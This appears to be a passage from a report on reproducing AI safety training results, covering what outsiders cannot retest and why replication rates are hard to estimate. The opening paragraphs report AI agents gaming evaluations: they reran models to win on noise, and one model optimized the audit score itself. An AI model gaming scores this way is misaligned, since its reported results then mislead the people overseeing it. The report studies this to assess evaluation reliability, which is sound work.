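The agents also sometimes tried to exploit noise. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of these the agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a higher score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of these reruns reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported result.

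Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 percent in a Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Sonnet 5 was optimizing the audit score itself, so the 65 percent is probably somewhat too high and is weaker evidence than the small models' audit results.

### What outsiders cannot retest

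All of these retests depended on downloadable models or a company's fine-tuning service. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists what an outsider would need in order to check typical claims about the most capable models. The last column gives the paper's own assessment, not a count of published papers.

| Claim | What a retest needs | What is typically missing |
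|---|---|---|
| The model refuses most harmful prompts | Prompts, scoring rules, exact model version | Prompts and instructions for the raters |
| Training made answers less toxic | Training settings, reward model, original model | Reward model and evaluation code |
| Outside testers found no dangerous capability | Test procedure, and the threshold with reasons for it | Both |

Even a relatively open release can omit information that outsiders need to check its claims. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside organizations published their own evaluations. But Anthropic had blacked out key parts of the risk assessment, and many of the capability tests used internal methods that nobody else could repeat.

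Outsiders can only partly check a safety claim about a private model. If they can send it questions, they can test it on new prompts, which may show that the claim is too broad. They cannot repeat the company's own test without its prompts and scoring rules. They also cannot train the model again with another seed, so they cannot learn whether the training method works reliably or produced one good model. If the company changes or withdraws the model, they can no longer test the original version even on new prompts.

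Companies have good reasons to keep some material private. Questions about weapons can be dangerous to publish, and once a prompt set is public, later models may be trained on it. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore propose three levels of disclosure. Researchers would normally publish everything needed for a rerun. If that would be dangerous, they would give reviewers confidential access. If that is also impossible, they could still describe the result but not use it to claim that a model is safe enough to release. Confidential review would catch errors and unsupported conclusions, though readers would have to trust the reviewers.

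### Why these cases do not give a replication rate

The successes and failures in these studies can't be combined into a meaningful success rate, because the standards for success differed. The safeguards that Hossain and colleagues applied had to withstand the most damaging of many attacks, while the automated methods in Chen and colleagues' study only had to beat an untrained model. Counting the seven safeguards as failures and the ten faults in Chen and colleagues' study as successes gives 10 successes out of 17, or 59 percent. If Chen and colleagues had studied 20 faults instead of ten, the rate could have risen to 74 percent without any change in the reliability of published research.

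The cases are also not a random sample. Researchers tend to retest results that are important or suspicious, and a failure makes a more interesting paper than a success. Teams that retest their own methods have the opposite incentive, to find that the methods still work. Many papers rerun older methods to compare them with a new one, but these reruns are not neutral either, because the team benefits if the older methods do badly.

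A single method can also partly succeed and partly fail when it is retested. RepNoise passed an exact rerun but failed with some new seeds. TAR's reported figures fell within the range of the reruns and its narrower claim may be correct, but its broad claim did not hold up.

To estimate a replication rate properly, researchers would have to list the eligible papers, sample from them at random, define success in advance, and publish every outcome. The psychology projects that found replication rates of 36 and 49 percent came much closer to this, and no comparable project appears to exist for safety training. With 50 papers and a true rate near one half, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If each replication took about four days on one machine, as in the sample preregistration, all 50 would take about 200 days on one machine or ten days on 20.
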